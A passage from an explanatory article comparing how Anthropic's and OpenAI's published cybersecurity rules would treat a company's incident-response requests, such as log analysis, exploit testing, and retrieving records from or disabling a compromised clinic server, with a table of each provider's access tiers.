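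The model should refuse this clearly. It can then draft a message asking the clinic, which may not know that anyone has broken in, to preserve the files and logs. If the clinic agrees to help, its own administrator can copy the records and return them. The technical work would be much the same, but the clinic would have authorized it.

The lead's last request is to disable the server. The lead can't tell from outside whether the clinic needs it for appointments or X-rays, and a sudden shutdown could destroy evidence. General guidance on disabling a server would be the wrong compromise, because the lead has no permission to disable this one by any method. The model can instead help the lead report the server to the police and ask the clinic or its hosting company to disconnect it. The firewall already keeps the server from reaching the distributor, so the company risks little by waiting for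 a response.

### Where the two providers' rules differ

The published rules lead to similar answers for most of these requests, but they are not identical.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Benign | Incident response, under Blue |
| Payload | Reverse engineering is benign, debugging malware prohibited | Malware analysis, under Blue |
| Detection rule | Benign, as defensive configuration | Not named for Blue, but part of security operations |
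| Isolation | Benign, as incident response | Incident response, under Blue |
| Perimeter block | Benign, as firewall configuration | Incident response, under Blue |
| Patched flaw | Confirming the flaw under Defense Access, developing an exploit under Red Team Access | Checking the patch under Blue, confirming an exploit under Red |
| Decoy | Not named | Not named |
| Retrieval | High-risk dual use, and banned without the owner's authorization | Banned without proper authorization |
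| Disabling | Prohibited | Banned without proper authorization |

Anthropic's list of benign uses applies to everyone, so a team without approval has clear grounds to complain if a classifier blocks its logs. OpenAI names most of the same tasks as uses of Blue. For its earlier GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI listed detection engineering (writing detection rules) among the tasks for which approved defenders would get fewer refusals.

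The test on the copy falls near a boundary between access tiers at both companies. If the lead already has an exploit and wants help confirming that it no longer works, Anthropic's wording for Defense Access seems to allow it, while OpenAI's description puts exploit validation under Red. To have the model develop a new exploit, the lead would need a higher tier at either company.

Anthropic defines exfiltration as moving stolen data from the data owner's devices to devices outside that owner's control. Retrieving the distributor's records from the clinic's server doesn't fit that definition, so the objection is to entering the server. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) prohibits "data exfiltration" even for approved users but doesn't define it, so the ban could also cover copying the records.

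The rules differ most if the clinic gives the distributor written permission to collect the records. OpenAI's rules allow this. Anthropic's basic approval covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Its separate approval for outside work is for services to customers, and the clinic isn't the distributor's customer. With Claude, it would be simplest for the clinic's administrator to copy the records.

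A mistaken block would also affect the lead differently at each company. Claude's own apps would normally show a notice and continue the work on an older model, so the distributor's plan should include checking that model's findings. OpenAI's API might return an error, and OpenAI could suspend access after repeated flags, so the plan should also include having another model ready.
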